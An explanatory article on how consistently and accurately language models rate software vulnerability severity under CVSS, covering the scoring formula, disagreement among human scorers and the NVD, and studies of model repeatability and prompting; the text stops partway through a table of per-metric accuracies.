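# How reliably language models assess vulnerability severity and communicate security risk

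## What a severity score measures and who assigns it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner did not intend to allow, such as reading private files or running commands on someone else's server. Organisations learn of far more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so someone has to rate how serious each one is. Human analysts used to do this, but the work is increasingly done by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The models read a description of a flaw and return a rating, often with advice on what to fix first. Because their ratings are judged against human ones, evaluating them requires knowing what a severity rating measures and where the human ratings come from.

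### From discovery to patch

Most vulnerabilities are handled in a similar way. The finder, who may be an outside researcher or a vendor employee, reports the flaw to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer checks that the flaw is real, works out what an attacker could do with it and writes a patch to fix it. If several companies ship the same faulty code, a coordinator may help them publish at the same time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a system for this work, VINCE-NT, which went live on 17 September 2026, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026). The vendor then issues an advisory, a notice that lists the vulnerable versions, describes the danger and links to the patch. Customers may install the patch soon afterwards, months later or never.

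The flaw usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, which consists of a public identifier and a short description. The identifier contains a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2004-0230 is a flaw that lets an attacker disable a service by sending it a specially crafted network packet. CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software vendors, assign the identifiers.

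People rate the flaw at several points on this route. When the report arrives, the maintainer rates the flaw as part of triage, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and how soon to act. Someone rates it again for the advisory and the CVE record. Each customer then has to decide how much the flaw matters on its own machines, which the published score does not measure.

### The eight metrics and the formula

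The published score is nearly always a number from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns the standard. Under version 3.1, released in 2019, an analyst picks a value for each of eight base metrics, and a formula calculates the score from those values.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
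|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (with Scope Changed: Low 0.68, High 0.5) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must act, for instance by opening a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
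| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary, for instance from a virtual machine to its host | Unchanged or Changed; no weight, but it selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much the attacker can read | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can shut the component down | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

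The full set of values is the vector, which analysts write as a string of abbreviations. The calculation runs in three steps.

- Impact sub-score: ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A). With Scope Unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × ISS. With Scope Changed, Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. With Scope Changed, the sum is first multiplied by 1.08. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

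A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone on the internet can exploit it reliably, without an account or help from a user, to gain complete control of the vulnerable component. In its vector, which begins AV:N/AC:L, Attack Vector is Network and Attack Complexity is Low. Privileges Required and User Interaction are both None, Scope is Unchanged, and Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability are all High. The impact sub-score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.915, so Impact is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum of Impact and Exploitability is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

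FIRST divides the scale into severity levels: None (0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10). This flaw is therefore Critical. If the attacker needed an ordinary user account first, Privileges Required would change from None to Low and its weight would drop from 0.85 to 0.62. That single change would lower Exploitability to 2.84 and the score to 8.8, making the flaw High instead of Critical.

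Suppose instead that the attacker needs no account but must persuade a user to click on something. User Interaction becomes Required, its weight also drops from 0.85 to 0.62, and the score is again 8.8. The eight metrics allow 2,592 vectors but the scale has only 101 possible scores, so a rater can choose the wrong metric values and still get the right score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it, so that others can see how the score came about.

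FIRST tells analysts choosing the values to assume a reasonable worst case, in which the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. They should count only consequences they are confident the attacker can achieve. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) illustrates this rule with a stolen administrator password. In one case, a remote attacker tricks a web server into revealing the password. The analyst has no evidence that the attacker can reach a login prompt, so only Confidentiality is High and the score is 7.5. Assuming the attacker could reach one would raise the score to 9.8. In the other case, a user already logged in to the machine extracts the password from the operating system. That user can log back in as administrator, so all three impacts are High and the score is 7.8, even though the attack is local.

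Severity scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. To build the formula, a FIRST working group assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted them into severity groups. It and the consultancy Deloitte & Touche then adjusted the parameters until the scores roughly matched the groups. The working group accepted deviations of half a point, so a combination of metric values that its members considered High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Because the formula was fitted to expert opinion in this way, a model whose score falls on the wrong side of a boundary by a tenth of a point has not necessarily misjudged the flaw.

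Version 3.1 also has optional metrics. The Temporal group covers factors that change over time, such as whether working attack code exists. If nobody has written an exploit and the vendor has released an official patch, the 9.8 above falls to 8.5. One Temporal metric, Report Confidence, records how certain it is that the flaw exists and works as described. The Environmental group lets an organisation adjust the score to its own systems. Most scorers publish only base metrics, and so do the analysts at the main US database, as NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains. The score that most people see therefore doesn't reflect any doubts the analyst had.

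FIRST released a successor, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, in November 2023. It replaces version 3.1's Temporal group with a Threat group and adds a Supplemental group that doesn't affect the score. Analysts no longer decide on Scope; they rate the harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. The calculation assumes the worst value for any Threat or Environmental metric left blank. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) introduces labels that show which groups of metrics went into a score. Version 3 was still more widely used than version 4 in 2025, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* by Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025).

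### Severity and risk

CVSS base scores measure severity, which is how bad a flaw is in itself. Risk is how likely the flaw is to harm a particular organisation, and how badly. A flaw scored 9.8 may pose almost no risk on a test machine with no network connection, while one scored 6.5 on a hospital's public login page may deserve immediate attention. Because people were using CVSS alone to assess risk, FIRST revised its documentation in 2019 to stress that CVSS should not be used that way.

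The payment card industry's security standard requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. Under such a rule, scoring a flaw 4.0 instead of 3.9 costs a merchant money, whether or not an attacker would ever exploit it.

Three other tools come closer to risk, each from a different side.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates it daily from signals such as the flaw's age, its vendor, online mentions and public exploit code. EPSS does not estimate how much damage an attack would do or account for any one organisation's defences.

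CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It does not score flaws or predict which ones will be exploited. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence that it hasn't been exploited, since attackers may have used it without anyone noticing.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that outputs an action instead of a score. In CISA's version, an analyst answers questions about exploitation, technical impact, automation and the effect on the organisation's mission and the public. The tree then gives one of four labels, in order of urgency: Track (patch on the normal schedule), Track*, Attend, and Act (patch as soon as possible).

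Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very little agreement among them. This is unsurprising because the systems answer different questions, but it matters when testing a language model. A model asked "how serious is this?" could give a good answer about severity and a poor one about urgency, or the reverse.

US policy has been moving toward ranking vulnerabilities by risk. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal agencies to prioritize patches by four factors: whether the asset faces the public internet, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. The CVSS score is not one of these factors, but the last one still reflects severity, so a model that misjudges technical impact will distort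 both this ranking and a CVSS base score.

### Who does the scoring

The organisation that maintains the vulnerable product, or a third party working for it, usually assigns the base score. These scorers know the code best, but a high score hurts their reputation. FIRST intends a vulnerability to get the same score whoever assigns it, though human scorers often disagree.

Bug bounty platforms, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, also need severity ratings because payments commonly depend on them. The researcher therefore gains from a high rating, while the company that pays gains from a low one.

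The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The database takes in each new CVE record within about an hour, and analysts then "enrich" it with details such as a severity score and a list of products. For most of CVSS's history, NIST aimed to do this for every CVE, including those already scored by the body that submitted them. Most researchers treat the resulting archive as ground truth when they test a model's ratings.

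A backlog of CVEs awaiting enrichment by NIST built up from early 2024 and never cleared. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its analysts had enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there," as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

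So NIST stopped trying to cover every CVE. Since that date it has given priority to three kinds. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) lists these as flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. All other CVEs go into the database marked "lowest priority", with no date for enrichment. NIST moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own score where the submitting body had supplied one. Users can request a score by email, which NIST will provide as resources allow.

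The number of reported vulnerabilities has kept growing, in large part because AI tools now help find them. More than 67,000 CVEs had appeared by mid-September 2026, with 96,000 forecast for the full year, according to O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. At their record 2025 pace, NIST's analysts would get through fewer than half of the full-year total.

Automated scoring is the obvious candidate to fill the gap this leaves, but the same gap makes automated scoring harder to check, just as more people need to check it against human scores. A low-priority CVE may have only the vendor's score, or none. Fewer flaws will get two independent human scores, which are the best evidence of how much competent people disagree.

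NIST has begun building a workflow in which AI agents help to enrich records, and presented early results at a webinar announced for 17 September (NIST, *ITL AI Webinar*, 2026). On 12 August, it asked for public comment on redesigning the National Vulnerability Database, posing 30 questions. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated". The questions include whether current severity scoring systems are good enough for an AI-driven environment (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026) and which tasks should stay under human review (TechInformed, *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*). Comments closed on 13 October. News coverage up to early December showed no decision, so the April rules still determine how much scoring humans do.

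CISA has been working to improve the text of CVE records. Its September 2026 white paper sets out plans to make them more accurate. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline figures for measuring progress. Better records would help both analysts and models, since neither can reliably infer from a two-line description that an attack requires an account if the author left that out.

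### Four questions for any rater

Four questions apply to both human analysts and language models. The first is whether the rater is consistent, giving a flaw the same rating on a second look or when it is described in other words. The second is whether the rater is accurate, which in practice means close to a reference label, the human rating chosen for comparison, with all the weaknesses such labels have. The third is which way the rater errs. Over-rating fills the patching queue with false emergencies and under-rating leaves real vulnerabilities unpatched, so two raters with the same accuracy can do very different harm. The fourth is whether the rater recognizes when a rating is uncertain. A rater who cannot tell whether the attacker in the worked example needs an account can give both scores, 9.8 if not and 8.8 if so, and say that this fact needs checking.

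## How consistently people and models rate the same flaw

How much it means when a model matches a human rating depends on how often humans match each other.

### How often analysts agree

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who had been scoring vulnerabilities with CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. The researchers randomly split them into two groups and gave each group a different set of four flaws to rate from written descriptions. Six of the eight flaws were of common types. The other two were weaknesses that help an attacker but do no damage by themselves, such as a server that reveals its software version.

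The study concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. Experienced scorers had told the researchers that people argue about these metrics, and rating them takes little knowledge of the product. The researchers took the correct ratings from FIRST's published worked examples.

| Flaw | Metric | Answer under FIRST's guidance | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, malicious web page | Attack Vector | Network | about 70% |
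| Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | Attack Vector | Local | about 60% |
| MyPalette, interception of network traffic | Attack Vector | Network | about 60% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 76% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 58% |
| Chrome, Acrobat and a database injection flaw | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% |
| Both cross-site scripting flaws | Scope | Changed | about 40% |

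Participants' comments show that they had trouble rating the attack vector of the Acrobat flaw. An attacker can exploit the flaw by emailing someone a PDF. The file arrives over the network, but the faulty code only opens documents on the user's own computer, so FIRST rates the attack vector as Local.

Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a website. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click a crafted link, and three quarters of participants counted that as user interaction. In the stored kind, the code is saved on the page and runs for every visitor. FIRST counts visiting the page as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. Whether a rater counts it can decide if the flaw is rated Critical or High.

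Scope caused the most confusion, and one participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins. About 60% of participants chose Unchanged for each of the five flaws, so the majority was right about three and wrong about two.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how many answers people got right. Those who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Fifty-seven percent thought the Availability metric covers access to data as well as the running of the service, but under FIRST's guide it does not cover access to data.

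These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement, because the researchers picked metrics and flaws that experienced scorers had named as troublesome. The figures are still hard to dismiss, because the flaws include the two types that topped a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

### Rating the same flaw nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rated a mix of two flaws they had rated before and two they had not seen. Wunder and colleagues found that 68% of these participants changed a severity level.

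That figure is the share of people who changed at least one rating. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. These figures are consistent with each other, because someone with an independent 43% chance of changing each of two ratings has a 1 − 0.57² = 68% chance of changing at least one. Of the 51 changes, 27 went up and 24 went down, which suggests that the participants were inconsistent rather than stricter or more lenient than before.

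A retest on ordinary flaws would probably find fewer changes. The researchers selected the Acrobat and stored cross-site scripting flaws for this retest because people had rated them inconsistently the first time. The other two flaws were the weaknesses that are harmless by themselves, which some participants thought nobody should score with CVSS at all.

### Discounting agreement by luck

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, and the fewer the options, the more often it happens. Kappa is a measure of agreement that discounts this:

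kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters give the same severity level to 60 out of 100 flaws, and would have matched on 40 if they had assigned levels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.33, which means the raters achieved a third of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

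Correcting for chance agreement matters most for metrics that nearly always take the same value. Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches*, collected 34,557 CVEs for which the NVD listed two scores, one from its own analysts and one from another body, usually the one that had issued the CVE. The NVD's analysts rated Attack Complexity Low for 95% of these flaws, and the other scorers did so for 83%. At those rates, they would agree about 80% of the time by chance (0.95 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.17). If they agreed 84% of the time, kappa would be only about 0.2.

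Kappa depends on the mix of flaws in a dataset, so values from different datasets are not strictly comparable. Unweighted kappa also treats rating a Critical flaw Low as no worse than rating it High. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more heavily, so it is the better choice for severity levels.

### Published scores disagree too

In the data Miranda and colleagues collected, the two published vectors differed in at least one metric for 22,646 flaws, or 66%. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, found much the same in a larger, overlapping set of 44,180 CVEs. Of the 266 issuers, 73% disagreed with the NVD on at least one metric for their median flaw.

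Much of this disagreement arises because some scorers tend to rate flaws higher or lower than others do. VulDB, a vulnerability database, scored 95% of its 2,659 flaws lower than the NVD did. Wordfence, which specialises in WordPress security, scored 437 of its flaws higher than the NVD did and 138 lower.

To find out why ratings differed, Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD, six issuers and other CVSS experts about examples. Some differences came from mistakes or ambiguous wording in the standard. Others were legitimate, since an issuer may know facts it never published, or its product may have a protection on by default that makes the attack harder.

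One of their cases is CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in runC, a tool that runs programs in isolated containers. The flaw lets an attacker break out of a container. SUSE and Red Hat shared one description of it and rated Attack Complexity High, while the NVD and Canonical shared another and rated it Low. Red Hat, the NVD and Canonical all held that the attacker needs no privileges. Two analysts who had built a working attack chose High for Privileges Required because the attacker needs administrator rights inside the container. By the CVSS formula, the NVD's vector gives a score of 8.6 and the analysts' gives 7.7. Red Hat's vector also gives 7.7, though it differs from the analysts' on two metrics.

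For a master's thesis at the University of Otago, *High Accuracy, Low Understanding* (2026), Airey ran a user study and tested automated scoring. Airey concluded that raters often disagree because vulnerability descriptions leave out information they need.

Zhang and colleagues approximated repeated ratings of the same flaw by grouping flaws that had word-for-word identical descriptions, the same weakness type and the same product. Microsoft had 159 such groups. It gave different vectors to flaws within 75 of them, and the NVD did so within 62. Vendors reuse template sentences for flaws that really do differ, so the different vectors don't necessarily reflect carelessness. But they limit how closely any model that reads only the description can match the NVD. A model that always gives identical text the same vector will contradict the NVD on at least one flaw in each of those 62 groups.

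Published scores may also agree more than independent scores would, because the second scorer can see the first score. The odds of disagreement were about eight times higher when the issuer scored first than when the NVD did, though the gap was smaller for vendors. This may be because issuers often adopt an NVD score that is already public.

Agreement seems to have improved recently. Between February 2025 and March 2026, 16% of issuers differed from the NVD on their median flaw, down from 48% before. But this comparison counts a flaw as an agreement if only the issuer scored it, so the figure would fall even if the only change were that NVD analysts scored fewer flaws.

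The four scoring systems that Koscinski and colleagues compared also differed in which flaws they ranked highest, and the type of weakness did not explain when they agreed. A team that switches from CVSS to EPSS will reorder its queue even if every rater is perfectly consistent.

### What this does to accuracy figures

*From Description to Score* (2025), which tests language models on more than 31,000 CVEs, acknowledges that published scores vary but treats them as ground truth. The test needs some reference scores, but this choice means the results measure how closely models match published scores, not necessarily how accurately they assess severity.

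In the data from Miranda and colleagues, the other scorers matched the NVD's entire vector for 34% of flaws. The small model that Dixit and colleagues trained on NVD labels matched it for 48.8% of a different set of flaws. It is more plausible that the model learned how NVD analysts turn descriptions into vectors than that it understands vulnerabilities better than the people who maintain the software.

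A model's measured accuracy can depend on who issued the ratings used to test it. Zhang and colleagues retrained an older language model, CVSS-BERT, and tested it separately against each issuer's ratings. On flaws rated by Wordfence, its accuracy on the User Interaction metric fell about 40% below the published figure.

Direct comparisons between models and analysts would help, but they are scarce. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies and found no controlled experiment that compared a model with analysts and measured the analysts' decisions. Only seven of the studies had published code, data or prompts, so most would be hard for outsiders to rerun.

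### Asking a model the same question twice

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different ratings. Several 2026 studies tested for this by running prompts repeatedly, but on the related task of finding bugs in code.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten runs of the same scan of Pillow, an image-processing library, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each run reported between 125 and 147 problems. Together they reported 243 distinct problems, of which only 56 appeared in all ten. Of the problems that rested on several separate judgements within a run, 73% appeared in all ten, compared with 16% of those that rested on one.

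*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark built around the security company Snyk's code scanner, repeated each scan five times with several models. Of the 158 model findings that matched the scanner's, 85% appeared in all five runs. The models also reported 161 problems that the scanner had not, of which only 14% appeared in every run and half appeared in just one. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave the same results in all three runs, though Gemini came close.

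Severity ratings are likely to vary less between runs than the results of bug hunting. A model hunting for bugs has to search a large body of code, and a small difference early on can lead it to a different part of that code. A model rating a known flaw reads one description and picks from two to four values per metric. The pattern in the Snyk results, where the doubtful answers were the unstable ones, may well apply to severity ratings too. If so, a rating that changes between runs is worth having a person check.

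The final score depends on how the user combines the runs. Suppose seven of ten runs give 9.8 because they treat the attacker as needing no account, and the other three give 8.8 because they treat an ordinary account as necessary. The average is 9.5, a score that neither reading supports.

Many users try to avoid this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 0. The model then always picks the most probable next word. This removes most of the variation but does not guarantee identical output. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change how it rounds them. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change. Providers also update models, sometimes without changing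 the name, and some hosted models don't offer a temperature setting.

Repeatable output can mislead too. If the model in the example above gave "no account" a 55% probability and "ordinary account" 45%, it would return 9.8 nearly every time at temperature 0, and the user would not see that the other answer was almost as likely.

### Changing the wording

A rewording test changes only the wording of a description and keeps every fact that bears on the eight metrics. Someone has to check that the facts are unchanged, because if any changed, a different rating may be correct.

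Airey examined which words drove the ratings of BERT and similar models, which are smaller and older than today's chatbots. Even when these models got a metric right, they frequently relied on indirect cues in the text rather than evidence that would justify the value. Such a model may rate the same flaw differently when an author rewords the description.

An error that Dixit and colleagues analysed shows how much a phrase can affect a severity score. The description of CVE-2024-0003 mentions both an "administrative service" and a "malicious user". NIST apparently inferred from the first phrase that the attacker needs high privileges, and scored the flaw 7.2. The fine-tuned model seems to have inferred from the second that the attacker needs none, and scored it 9.8. NIST and the model agreed on the other seven metrics. Nobody tested a different wording in this case, but writing "malicious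 administrator" might have changed the result.

### Changing the surroundings

A flaw's severity rating should sometimes change with the product it appears in. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, scores 10 in the NVD. The software company Wibu-Systems rated it 8.6 in one product, where the attacker needs a valid certificate, and Critical in another, where the attacker needs no credentials. A model that returned 10 for both would be consistent but would miss this difference. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests whether models can adjust ratings in this way, using CVEs that security experts rescored for specific products.

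A flaw's rating should not depend on where it appears in a prompt or which other flaws appear with it. This matters because vendors often disclose flaws in batches. Miranda and colleagues identified batches as consecutive CVEs with similar descriptions, and found that the NVD often gave a whole batch the same score while issuers varied theirs. For example, the NVD scored a batch of 166 cross-site scripting flaws in Adobe products at 5.4, but Adobe gave one of them 4.3 because the attacker would have to persuade someone to open a crafted file or visit a particular site.

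Uniform scores like these could come from sound judgement or from copying, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. The same would be true of a model given all 166 descriptions at once. A tester could find out by having the model rate each flaw alone, then in the batch, then in the batch with the order shuffled.

In the batch study, Miranda and colleagues analysed scores that people had already published, and never compared a model's ratings inside and outside a batch. The study does not report that scoring related flaws together reduces inconsistency, although Ullah and colleagues cite it as evidence for this.

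One test of CVSS-BERT added context by putting the name of the scoring body at the start of each description. That name was among the most influential words for all eight metrics. This is desirable in a model trained to imitate different scorers, but it suggests that the same description could get different ratings under different names.

### Scores that contradict their own vectors

A model's CVSS ratings can also be checked without human labels, by seeing whether the vector, score and severity level it writes out contradict one another.

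Dixit and colleagues had Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, rate a sample of 2,000 CVEs before training it for the task. The model's score matched the one calculated from its own CVSS vector in only 3.4% of cases, and its severity label matched its score in 37.0%.

The model probably never did the calculation. It had to write the score directly, while the formula involves a chain of decimal multiplications and sometimes a fifteenth power. People don't do this in their heads either, and 77% of the participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues used an online calculator. After Dixit and colleagues trained the model on NVD records that listed the metrics before the score, its scores matched its vectors 99.8% of the time and its labels matched its scores every time.

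Ordinary code solves the problem without any training. The model outputs only the eight metric values, and a short program applies the formula and looks up the level. The researchers' calculator reproduced the published score for all 86,870 CVEs in their data. The same vector then always gets the same score, and any remaining error is a misjudged metric, which a reviewer can find by reading the eight values.

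Recalculating scores also helps separate arithmetic mistakes from errors of judgement. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how models misjudge bug bounty reports, does this by comparing the score a model wrote with the score calculated from its vector. The errors of judgement can be large. In one of the study's examples, reading a single metric differently changes the score by up to 1.4 points.

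Calculating a score from a vector in code does not correct errors in the vector. For the untrained Phi-3.5-mini, computing the severity level from the vector raised the share of correct levels from 20.8% to 43.5%, but the average error in the score grew from 1.58 points to 2.08. Only 2.4% of the model's vectors matched the NVD's exactly, and the scores it had made up happened to be closer to the NVD's than those computed from its vectors.

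Frontier models in late 2026 are far better at arithmetic than Phi-3.5-mini, so they should contradict themselves much less often. Doing the calculation outside the model takes very little compute, so there is still little reason to leave it to the model.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistency matters because a rater that gives the same flaw different scores can't be right every time, but consistent scores can still be wrong. A model that scored every flaw 9.8 would pass every repetition and rewording test, regardless of how severe the flaws were.

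The same limit applies to a majority vote over several runs. Suppose a model judges Privileges Required correctly 70% of the time and its mistakes in different runs are independent. A majority of three runs will then be right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). But if the model errs because the description omits that the attacker needs an account, all three runs will probably make the same mistake, and voting won't correct it.

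Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Dixit and colleagues compared their trained Phi-3.5-mini with a much simpler classifier based on the words and phrases in each description. They emphasise that the two systems err on different CVEs, and that at least one of them gave the correct severity level for 75.8% of flaws.

Their figures also show that the two systems were often wrong on the same flaws. Phi-3.5-mini was wrong on 30.1% of flaws and the classifier on 32.8%. Both were wrong on 24.2%, compared with about 10% (0.301 × 0.328) if their errors had been independent. Kappa, calculated on whether each system was right or wrong on each flaw, is 0.66. Both had learned from the same NVD labels and read the same descriptions, so a missing detail was likely to mislead both. Errors may overlap less between models from different companies, but those models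 still lack the same details when they read the same text.

Human scorers can also agree on a wrong rating. Three organisations agreed that an attacker needs no privileges to exploit the runC flaw, and a fourth working from the same descriptions might well have agreed with them. Analysts who had run the attack concluded that the attacker does need privileges.

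## Scoring a flaw from its public description

A system that scores flaws from their CVE records reads the description, chooses a value for each of the eight metrics and calculates the score from those values. A tester then compares the result with a reference label. One record that Dixit and colleagues examined shows how misjudging a flaw's impact can distort its score. According to the description of CVE-2024-0257, the robotics program RoboDK has a heap-based buffer overflow, meaning that it writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Opening a particular project file triggers the overflow, which may crash the program. The researchers' fine-tuned model rated Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability all High, as many buffer overflows deserve, which produced a score of 7.8. The NVD's analysts had counted only a limited loss of availability and scored the flaw 3.3. The model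 agreed with them on the other five metrics, but its signed error was +4.5.

### The description and the prompt

The usual input is the description alone, often only a sentence or two. In the data for *From Description to Score*, half the descriptions had 271 characters or fewer, and the shortest had 28. Adding standard reference material helps little. In the same study, also giving the models each flaw's weakness type and product identifiers barely changed accuracy on 1,000 CVEs. *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?* (Marchiori, Donadel and Conti, 2025) added the official text on each weakness type, including its common consequences, and Google's Gemma 3 got worse at rating the three impact metrics. General text about what buffer overflows can do may lead a model to rate those consequences instead of the specific flaw's.

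A prompt can be zero-shot, with only instructions, or few-shot, with worked examples as well. The evidence on whether examples help is mixed. *From Description to Score* tried zero, two, five and ten examples on 6,000 CVEs, and two worked best. Marchiori and colleagues tried three and saw no overall gain. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a clear gain with all three general models it tested, probably because it chose examples more carefully. For each flaw, it selected similar examples from FIRST's documentation, which explains its worked examples, and included one for each value the metric could take.

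Examples helped most where the models did not know a scoring convention. Under FIRST's guidance, Scope is Changed for stored cross-site scripting, because the faulty code runs on a server while the damage happens in a visitor's browser. The best of the three models got this right for 11 of 72 such flaws without examples and for 59 with them. One model had understood the attack but reasoned that it crossed no boundary, because the same application managed both the server and the page. About 60% of the human scorers in the survey by Wunder and colleagues gave the same wrong answer. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not help.

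Another way to supply the conventions is to write them out as rules. For *Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models for Automating CVSS Score Prediction* (2025), Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues built a knowledge graph made up of a decision tree of questions for each metric. Security experts reviewed the trees, and the researchers rewrote each path as a plain instruction. One instruction is to choose Adjacent for Attack Vector if the attacker must be on a neighbouring network, such as the same Wi-Fi. With these rules in the prompt, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 82.6%, and DeepSeek's from 47.8% to 78.3%.

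These gains were measured on sets of 100 CVEs per metric, which the researchers had balanced so that no value dominated. GPT-4o with the rules rated Attack Complexity correctly for 83% of its set, but in the NVD's 2024 data only 5.7% of flaws have the value High. Suppose the model is right 83% of the time on both High and Low. Out of 1,000 real flaws, it would correctly rate 47 of the 57 High ones but would also rate 160 of the 943 Low ones as High. Someone who answered Low every time would be right for 94%. The test shows that rules help a model distinguish the values, but the model could still be less accurate on real flaws than a constant answer.

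Studies also disagree about whether to ask for all eight metrics at once or one at a time. Marchiori and colleagues found that asking for one at a time lowered accuracy and took eight times as many queries. But according to the review by Ullah and colleagues, *AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) found that models agreed better with published scores when they worked metric by metric. Marchiori and colleagues used mostly small models, so anyone building such a system should test both methods on the model they intend to use.

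### Six general models, metric by metric

*From Description to Score* is the broadest test of general models among these studies. The researchers gave more than 31,000 CVE descriptions from 2019 to 2024 to six models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. The prompt included two examples and asked for the eight metric values but not the score. The reference labels came from the public CVE list, which largely uses scores from the many bodies that issue CVEs rather than from NVD analysts.

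Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest is the majority-class baseline, which assigns every flaw the metric's most common value. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy GPT-5 closed.

| Metric | Most common value every time | GPT-5 | Range of the other five models | Share of the gap GPT-5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 79.0–89.4% | 56% |
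| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 77.7–81.9% | 5% |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 58.5–69.7% | 44% |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 75.2–87.9% | 70% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 69.5–76.1% | 27% |
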